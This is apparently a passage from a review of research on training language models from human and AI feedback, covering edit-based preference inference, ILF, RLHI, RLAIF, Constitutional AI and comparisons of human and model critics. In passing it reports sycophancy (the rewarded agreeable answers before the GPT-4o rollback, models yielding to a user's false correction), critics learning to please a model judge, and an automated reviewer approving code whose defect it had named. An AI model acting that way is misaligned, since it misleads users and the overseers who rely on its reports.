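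PROSE then breaks the description into separate rules and checks each one against relevant earlier samples. A model scores how well each sample supports the rule, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly supports it), and the program deletes the rule if the average is below a threshold. For example, if "write shorter sentences" scored −1, −2 and +1 on three earlier samples, its average would be about −0.67, and a program with a threshold of 0 would delete it. The program would keep a rule asking for a neutral tone if all three samples had one.

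With four models from the Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families, PROSE improved writing quality by 33% over CIPHER. Adding earlier samples to the prompt as examples raised the improvement to 47%, but that combination was at most 9% better than the examples alone. A reviewer who pastes in a few pieces of their own writing may therefore get most of the benefit, though the written description has the added advantage that the user can read and correct it. GPT-4o simulated the users in all these tests, so the percentages measure how well the method recovers preferences that the researchers assigned to a model.

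Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a new test because they found several faults in PRELUDE. Some of its preferences, such as "clear", described what models do anyway. The simulated user edited only unsatisfactory drafts, so a barely acceptable draft went unedited, just like an excellent one. The edit distance also varied considerably between drafts that a model had written from identical preferences, and it was only weakly related to how accurately the method had inferred the preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also objected that a draft influences the person editing it, who may settle for something they would never have written. Users in the new test therefore write their own version from scratch. This gives cleaner evidence, but it requires the work that most people use a model to avoid.

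### Simulated and real users in a style task

Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of the task with both GPT-4o and people as users. GPT-4o wrote summaries of Wikipedia articles, and the user revised them for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The researchers compared three approaches. One learned nothing from the user, another put up to five earlier pairs of drafts and edits into the prompt, and the third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

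With simulated users, both learning methods did better than the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving, which on its own would suggest that both methods work. With people, the examples brought no significant improvement between the first and the last of ten summaries. The running list did, but only eight people were in that group, and all of them appeared to have only cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing.

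The two kinds of user also edited differently. The table compares their final summaries for children.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary (different words ÷ all words) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |

People shortened the summaries, while GPT-4o simplified them. GPT-4o failed to learn from people's changes. In one case it correctly inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter because the rule set no length limit. A program could have enforced a rule such as "Keep it under 70 words" by counting the words.

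The human results are shaky. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished, and the researchers excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, so 30 remained. Some of those who changed nothing may have been satisfied with the summary, although the conclusions held under looser exclusion rules. The remaining participants showed signs of fatigue, which may explain why they cut text rather than rewrote it. Real reviewers also get tired, so tests with a simulated user that rewrites every draft do not show what a method can learn from someone in a hurry.

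The study also casts some doubt on edit distance as a measure of satisfaction. People rated each summary before editing it, and their ratings correlated only weakly with how much they changed (−0.32). A person may leave a mediocre draft alone because fixing it is too much trouble, and that draft would still get a good score under the formula.

### Whether edited text sounds like its writer

If a draft shapes its editor's taste, the editor may be satisfied with a final text that doesn't sound like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people, on tasks such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Participants wrote some of the texts alone from a list of details. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft, which they edited to sound like themselves.

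The researchers measured style with a model that converts a text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Editing moved the drafts closer to the participant's own unassisted writing than to other people's, so participants were adding their own habits, not just making the text sound more human. But the edited texts were still much closer to the language model's style than to the participants' own (by 1.43 standard deviations). They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like the same person's unassisted writing, because participants changed different things but all left some of the language model's style in place.

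The changes were often small. People added contractions, removed em dashes, replaced "assistance" with "help" or switched to British spelling. Some cut flowery language, changing "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added the kinds of clichés that professional writers had removed from model prose, which is another reason not to treat expert taste as everyone's standard. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, so a program inferring style from such edits would have to distinguish style changes from factual corrections.

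The participants did not notice the gap. They rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). When asked how they wanted to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft as it was.

Part of the gap may come from the method. The unassisted texts were written for different tasks from the edited ones, and a person's apology may not resemble their wedding vows. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this could understate how well the edited texts captured the writers' style. The details were also fictitious, and the vows were not meant for a real partner.

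It is also debatable whether the measurement should overrule the writer. If preference is the standard, a writer who is happy with the text has what they wanted, and the remaining traces may be features they don't care about. But a preference formed after reading a draft is not quite the one they would have had without it. A recipient who knows the writer well may also notice something the writer missed, though the study did not test readers. A writer who worries about this can write a paragraph alone before asking for the draft, both to compare with the draft and to paste into the prompt as an example.

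## Turning feedback into training

A reviewer who deletes "quite incredibly" from one draft may have to delete a similar phrase from the next. A program can prevent this by inferring the reviewer's preference and adding it to later prompts. Training the model on feedback can improve its first drafts even when the context contains no feedback. But developers first have to convert people's reactions to old outputs into a signal about new ones, which usually loses some of the information.

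### What a comparison leaves out

In ordinary RLHF, a reviewer's judgement is recorded as a choice between two outputs. Suppose one draft about the Great Fire gives the wrong duration in neutral prose, another gives the right duration but calls the destruction "quite incredible", and the reviewer chooses the second. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the reviewer valued the correct duration or liked the excited prose. A reward model can separate the two explanations only by training on many other pairs.

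A written critique such as "the second draft has the right duration, but cut 'quite incredible'" immediately separates the factual judgment from the stylistic one. It also records that the better draft has a fault, which a comparison cannot do.

### Training on revisions

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced a method that uses such comments, called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). It works in a loop:

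1. **Refine.** A person writes feedback on a model's output. A model receives the original input, the output and the feedback, and generates several revisions.
2. **Select.** A model picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback.
3. **Fine-tune.** Developers train the original model further to produce the chosen revision from the input alone.
4. **Repeat.** People comment on the new model's outputs, and the process starts again.

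The third step trains the model to keep making the correction. The training example leaves out the first draft and the feedback, so the model has to learn to write the improved version straight away.

For the second step, a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The score is

**score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))**

A revision with probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" would score 0.75. Scheurer and colleagues averaged the scores from five wordings of the question.

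"Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale" tested imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) on summaries of Reddit posts, using versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. For each post, they also chose between two other summaries and wrote their own. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

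| Method | Summaries ranked above the human-written one |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on first drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, then the best of 64 summaries according to a reward model | 50.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate evaluation. ILF's lead over training on human-written summaries could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The reward model, trained on the annotators' comparisons, had a larger effect. Using it to choose among 64 summaries from the original model, without any ILF, beat every fine-tuned model, although generating 64 summaries for each request takes a lot of computation. The written comments therefore added to the benefit of the comparisons but did not replace them.

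Evaluators preferred the revisions to the first drafts 59.4% of the time when the model revised without feedback, 63.9% with feedback, and 69.1% with feedback and selection. Even the selected revisions addressed the main point of the feedback only 57.4% of the time. If the training examples were similar, over 40% missed the annotator's main point. The main experiment ran the loop only once, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of repeating it.

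Newer models revise better, and an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shows more clearly what a score leaves out. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, they trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B still got about 29% of its training questions wrong in all four attempts. When every attempt earns 0, the rewards don't show which one came closest.

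The researchers then gave the trained model critiques of its failed solutions. When told only that a solution was wrong, the model solved 7.1% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%), but a step-by-step critique raised the share to 55.4%. Models or simple rules produced all the critiques, so the experiment does not show whether people would write equally good ones.

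Zhang and colleagues built critiques into training. When all of a model's attempts at a question fail, it receives critiques and tries again. The method then adds some of the new attempts to the training data, giving priority to correct ones. Averaged over eight tests, Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.1%, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used only scores. Qwen3-8B went from 64.5% to 68.3%, and reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques.

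A critique can lead a model to a solution it would not have found alone, but how much the model learns from that solution depends on the training method. Adding critiques and training on one randomly chosen retry raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by only 0.6 points. Choosing better retries added 0.7, and giving extra weight to successful wording to which the model had assigned a low probability added another 3.1.

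### Training reviewers and editors

Written feedback can also train a model to review. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected comments on the helpfulness of model responses from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions. Other annotators then edited the responses according to the comments, so the edits also show how someone other than the commenter understood each comment.

The researchers used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits. When a user makes a request, a third model drafts a response, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it. Unlike in ILF, where the drafting model learns from the correction, the drafting model here can stay the same because the other two have learned to review and edit. *HelpSteer3* reports that results improve further when the system generates more drafts, comments and edits for each request, though this takes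 more computation.

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

Paid annotation is slow, but users comment on outputs every day without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
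| New request | 40.4% |
| Another try at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another try without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

In 83% of messages after the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

Detecting feedback automatically is harder than these percentages suggest. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. The model found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. GPT-4o may do better, but a training set collected this way will probably miss many corrections and include messages that weren't meant as corrections.

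Jin and colleagues used the detected feedback in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In one version, Llama 3.1-8B rewrites a reply using the user's next message, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. This uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. For a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, DPO increases the margin

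**margin = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]**

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy from before training. The margin starts at 0 and grows as training makes the model favour the rewrite more.

The model also receives a summary of the user's preferences, based on their earlier conversations, because users want different things. Of 5,000 WildChat users, about 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones. A second version of RLHI works without user complaints. The model generates 64 replies to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and the worst as a training pair.

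As a test, OpenAI's o3 read the histories of 100 users and judged whether each would prefer the trained model's replies or ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training of Llama 3.1-8B | Replies preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3% |

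Rewriting replies without the feedback (second row) produced about 70% of the improvement, so the users' comments contributed the remaining 5.7 points. Ten human participants preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one about 73% of the time, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the comments from the effect of rewriting.

The training conversations were also partly artificial. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new replies, so the users had been commenting on different replies from the ones in the training data. For maths, the researchers used only simulated users, which pointed out steps that human annotators had marked as wrong, without giving a correction. Training on these messages raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

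### Learning from the user's next message

A rewrite gives the model a better reply to imitate but doesn't show which words in the old reply caused the complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) estimates each word's role using self-distillation, in which a model learns from how it behaves when given more information.

In their example, the user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Let x be the conversation before the reply, y the reply, and o the user's objection. The program calculates how likely the model was to write each token of the old reply, first without the objection and then with it in the prompt. The difference is the training signal:

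**signal for token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)**

The table works this through with invented probabilities and natural logs.

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with the objection | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

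The comma receives most of the negative signal because a model shown the objection would almost always have stopped after "YES". Given the comma, the objection makes "water" half as likely and leaves the probability of the last two words unchanged. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, so the model is more likely to stop after one word the next time a user asks for YES or NO only. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have penalized the correct answer too.

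The method needs no ratings and no new reply, and irrelevant messages have little effect on it. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the second request hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signal stayed close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to the same instruction, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, where a program checks explicit requirements. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved only slightly. The researchers suggest that weaker models benefit less from the method because they are worse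 at interpreting the user's message.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the replies in these conversations reduced Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the replies came from older models, and users had often complained about them, so they were poor examples to imitate. The drop supports the claim that the improvement came from the users' reactions.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. Another model simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version over 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, Qwen3-4B soon adapted. Real users are less consistent and may not comment on every reply.

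The formula doesn't check whether the user is right. If a user insists that the Great Fire destroyed only 1,300 houses and the model tends to give way, the correct "13,000" will get a negative signal, and training will reinforce the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt for how the model should interpret what users say.

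### Training on edits

An edit gives more direct evidence than a complaint, because the user has written the replacement text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways to train on it. Suppose a user deletes "quite incredibly" from a draft:

- **As a demonstration**, the edited draft is a text to imitate.
- **As a preference**, the edited draft is better than the original, and DPO can train on the pair.
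- **As a cost**, the deletion has an edit distance of two words. A model can learn to predict this cost, and training can then favour drafts that need few changes.

Their theory depends on an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y → y′) be the probability that a user changes draft y into y′, and let π* be the ideal model for that user. The assumption is

**q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y)**

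If the ideal model were four times as likely to write the neutral sentence as the excited one, the user would be four times as likely to remove "quite incredibly" as to add it. The theory also assumes that each edit has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal text. It follows that

**distance from the ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing**

where distance measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are, from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.2 and a starting distance of 0.5, editing brings the distance down to 0.4 or less. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly could still be 0.4 away from the ideal, no matter how many edits it sees.

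Imitation therefore suits users who edit thoroughly. DPO works better with light edits because it requires only that the edited text be better than the original, not that it be good, but the training data must cover enough different outputs for the comparisons to be informative. Training on the cost is most efficient when the cost follows a simple pattern.

Misra and colleagues tested the theory with Llama 3.1-8B as the writer and Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. A "strong" user corrected a draft for all of its preferences, and a "weak" one for only some. After training, all models wrote for the strong user. The table shows the average editing per draft, relative to the draft's length, so lower is better.

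| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation was much less useful for summaries when the edits were light. No method was best in every case. The last row shows results for a program that tries the different trained models on new requests and gradually shifts towards those whose drafts need the least editing. Misra and colleagues emphasise that it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but its lead over combined training was only 0.003, well within the variation between runs.

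The experiment had no human participants and left out training on cost, which was difficult to implement. DPO and the combined training produced models that repeated text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the edits. Real users would have to delete those repetitions unless the application removed them first.

### How much noise is too much?

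Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about learning from users. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new replies to old prompts, then trained two weaker models on these replies. GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint about the original reply for some training sets and only the prompt for others. The results below are for WildChat conversations. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

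| Training replies | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random prompts, complaint not used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To prompts that led to complaints, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To prompts that led to complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

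Compared with training without the complaints, using them raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its level before training. Mistral's still rose greatly, but the gain came from copying a stronger model and was larger without the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

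The scoring may also have disadvantaged the feedback. For a second set of conversations, a reward model compared replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. It scored the reply written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases when given only the original prompt, and in 48% when also given the complaint. If a user asks for labels on a chart in a second message, adding them improves the answer, but a judge given only the first message may treat the labels as unnecessary. The title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a later paper that cites Liu and colleagues, expresses a more favourable view of such feedback.

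Jin and colleagues' results fit fairly well with the idea that the scoring hid some of the benefit. Using feedback added 5.7 points when the judge was given the user's history, but only half a point (35.2% against 34.7%) on AlpacaEval, which has no particular user. MT-Bench has no particular user either, though, so the scoring does not account for all of Liu and colleagues' results.

Both sides agree that raw conversations contain a lot of bad feedback. In Jin and colleagues' tests, training on rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points when reward models filtered the data, but by only 2.5 without filtering, so most of the gain depended on this automated step. Self-distillation seems less sensitive to noise. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval from randomly chosen conversations, although it lost 0.6 on hard maths and coding prompts.

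Training a model to repeat replies that users praised could also make it less safe. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

### Labels from people and from models

Developers can avoid noisy user feedback by having a model supply the judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge chooses between two outputs, and training continues much as in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output with the probability that a model does. How well RLAIF works depends on how closely the two probabilities agree.

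The best-known comparison of human and AI labels is a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, cited in reviews from 2025 and 2026. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on human and AI labels for summarisation and helpful dialogue, but they rated the model trained on AI labels as more harmless. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that RLAIF worked even when the judge and the model in training started from the same model, so the judge does not have to be stronger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously calls RLAIF competitive "in some settings".

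AI feedback can look better than it is when the starting examples are weak. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that developers often used a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the example answers for the first stage of training and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to give feedback in the second. When GPT-4 also wrote the examples, fine-tuning on them alone worked better than the existing RLAIF methods. Part of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from access to a better model, much as it did for Mistral in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

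*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* repeats a common description of human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. If each of 11 people independently has a 70% chance of choosing the better output, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. A model judge that favours longer answers will probably still favour them if it is run 11 times. The description is only a rough guide, because people share biases too, as the agreeable answers rewarded before the GPT-4o rollback suggest.

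Human and AI labels can also be combined. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes a hybrid method from 2024, developed because basic RLAIF had made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, with a proof that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions. The human labels show where the model judge goes wrong, which more AI labels could not show.

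### Writing rules instead of judging outputs

In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model applies it to individual outputs. In the first stage, the model critiques and revises its own replies according to the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues describe this stage as ILF with feedback written by a model instead of a person. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model on its choices.

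The original method used AI labels to make the model less harmful, which reduced the need for human judgements about harm but didn't remove people from training. The people still involved had more influence, because one sentence in a constitution can affect every comparison the judge makes. A badly worded principle can produce thousands of consistently bad labels, compared with the single bad label a reviewer adds by wrongly preferring a gushing draft.

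People who write rules also have to anticipate problems that a reviewer would notice only on reading a draft. A model could use the rule "Keep a neutral tone in historical accounts" to remove "quite incredibly" from accounts of many events. "Prefer the answer with the correct dates" is just as clear, but a model that has wrongly learned that the Great Fire burned for two weeks will follow the rule and still choose the wrong draft.

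## Human and automated critiques compared

Any critic, human or automated, can miss a real fault or report one that isn't there. Two measures keep these failures apart. Suppose a long account of the Great Fire contains five errors. A person writes four comments on it, three of which identify real errors. A critic model writes ten comments, four of which do. If no two comments concern the same error, then

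**recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults**

**precision = comments that report a real fault ÷ all comments**

The person has a recall of 60% (3/5) and a precision of 75% (3/4). The model has a recall of 80% but a precision of 40%. Recall is d in the formula for accuracy after review, and false alarms can raise b. Which critic is more useful therefore depends on whether anyone will check the model's ten comments before the revision.

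Calculating recall requires a list of all the faults, and the choice of list can favour either human or automated critiques. For example, a list of faults that people found leaves out the ones they missed.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on the same code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of Python code generated by ChatGPT. In one example, a function was supposed to reject any file outside the directory "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a similarly named directory would also pass.

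The researchers tested critics on two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and wrote a description of each. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained natural errors in ChatGPT's code. These are more realistic but easier for people to find, since a human rater had already noticed each one.

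The human critics came from the pool of contractors who rated outputs for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. Contractors from the same pool then compared four critiques of the same code at a time. They knew what the bug was but not who had written each critique, and nobody rated their own. They judged whether a critique caught the bug, whether it omitted anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.

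Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones over 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. However, the models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, CriticGPT less so than ChatGPT.

The balance between catches and false alarms is partly a setting. To produce a final critique, the program generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

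**reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised**

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training.

Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

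McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance, why the contractors caught fewer bugs than the models. The contractors wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to find. Longer critiques catch more bugs, so the models probably did better partly because they wrote more.

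The researchers also acknowledge that some people could surely have beaten the models. The contractors were typical of the people who did this work for OpenAI, not of the best programmers. The researchers used short code, with no multi-file projects, and did not examine bugs spread over many lines.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Persuasive critiques may also have led people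 to mark down some good answers.

### Omissions and mistakes on other tasks

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference on nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, maths and programming. GPT-4 graded written critiques from 1 to 10, with a reference critique fixed at 8. GPT-4-turbo's critiques averaged 7.84 and the human annotators' averaged 5.61. When the critics only had to score the answers, people did slightly better. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the reference scores, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo.

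The grading probably favoured GPT-4-turbo, because the reference critiques were its own drafts, which people had checked and revised, and the grader belonged to the same family of models. The failures the researchers found in the critiques are more informative than the grades.

| Failure | Share of GPT-4-turbo's failures | Share of people's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an error | 18.0% | 21.2% |
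| Missing or poor suggestions for revision | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| Treating correct content as wrong | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Other mistakes in the critique | 15.8% | 15.3% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that people's critiques omit more but contain fewer mistakes than GPT-4-turbo's. The table shows that omissions made up a larger share of the failures in people's critiques and mistakes a smaller share, but not how often either occurred. If people's critiques had more failures overall, they could have contained just as many mistakes. The explanation for the difference is similar to the one for CriticGPT, since the annotators wrote fewer, more general comments and sometimes lacked specialist knowledge.

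### Training critics on the revisions they lead to

A critique can impress a rater without helping anyone fix the problem. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore rewarded critics for the revisions that followed. In their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), a critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer produces five revisions from each critique. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the original answer. The value of a critique is

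**critique utility = (revisions judged better + ½ × revisions judged equal) ÷ all revisions**

If three of the five revisions are better, one is equal and one is worse, the utility is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques with high utility.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same critics on the judge's preferences between pairs of critiques, without using any revisions. With Llama 3-8B as the critic, revised answers to school maths problems were right 58.1% of the time before training, 60.8% after training on preferred critiques and 71.0% after RCO. On harder maths problems, training on preferred critiques lowered accuracy from 25.4% to 21.9%, while RCO raised it to 32.3%.

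Human evaluators then compared RCO's critiques of 200 answers, and the revisions that followed, with those of three other critics. The table shows RCO's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Other critic | RCO's lead on critiques | RCO's lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, untrained as a critic | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
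| Llama 3-70B, untrained as a critic | 50.5 | 19.5 |

Critiques from the preference-trained critic and the 70B model led to revisions of about the same quality, even though people liked the former almost as much as RCO's and clearly disliked the latter. Yu and colleagues report that preference training produced thorough analysis but vaguer suggestions and occasional errors, while RCO's critiques more often set out steps that a model could follow. The 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques is therefore weak evidence that they would have led to better code.

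No person wrote critiques in this experiment. A model judge also decided which revisions counted as better during training, so a critic could learn to encourage whatever the judge prefers.

### Current models in code review

Studies from 2026 show that automated critics still raise many false alarms, but they do not show that these critics catch more than people do. They do not repeat the CriticGPT test, in which people and models looked for the same known bugs. Several instead count how many of the human comments on a pull request (a proposed code change) a tool reproduces. This method automatically gives the original reviewers perfect recall and gives the tool no credit for bugs they missed. A second person would not reproduce every comment either, just as professional writers editing the same paragraphs often chose different passages to edit.

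*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revises the code using only an automated review tool's comments, and the tests check whether the revision resolves the issues the human reviewers raised. Like RCO, this judges a critique by its results. Current tools found about 40% of the issues, which seems to be a combined figure, since Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, cite 41.5% for four tools together and 20–32% for single tools.

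*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) starts from reported bugs rather than human comments and traces each bug to the pull request it came from. The best review agents detected about a third of these bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. This selection puts human reviewers at a disadvantage, because they had presumably missed these bugs. Catching a third of them is useful, but it doesn't show that the agents would also have caught the bugs that human reviewers found.

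In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), people checked 150 comments by 11 review tools and judged that 91 (60.7%) identified real issues. Precision can be much lower when a tool has to be exhaustive. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden issue produced so many spurious findings that the real ones were hard to pick out. Yang and colleagues put precision in that benchmark at about 5% when recall was high. The trade-off between recall and precision found with CriticGPT therefore persists in newer systems. Neither benchmark reports precision for human reviewers, so the size of the gap between human and automated precision is unknown.

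People and models also comment on different things. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) examined 2,000 automated reviews and found that security made up 2.0% of their output, compared with 19.1% for human reviewers. Code design made up 16.2% of the automated output and 3.6% of the human output. When the automated reviews addressed security or correctness, engineers acted on them about as often as on human reviews. The problem was therefore more the rarity of these comments than their quality.

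An automated reviewer may identify a defect and still approve the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. The Haiku model, at high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Recall is therefore higher when measured by comments than by verdicts, and a person who reads only the verdicts misses the defects named in those 16 reviews.

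### When the reviewer knows the project

People's advantage over automated reviewers is largest on files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. No test suite can establish whether an instruction in these files is true or necessary. Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 concerns people had raised about these files in 446 pull requests, then had three agents review the same changes with access to the whole project. Two people judged whether each agent had raised the same concerns.
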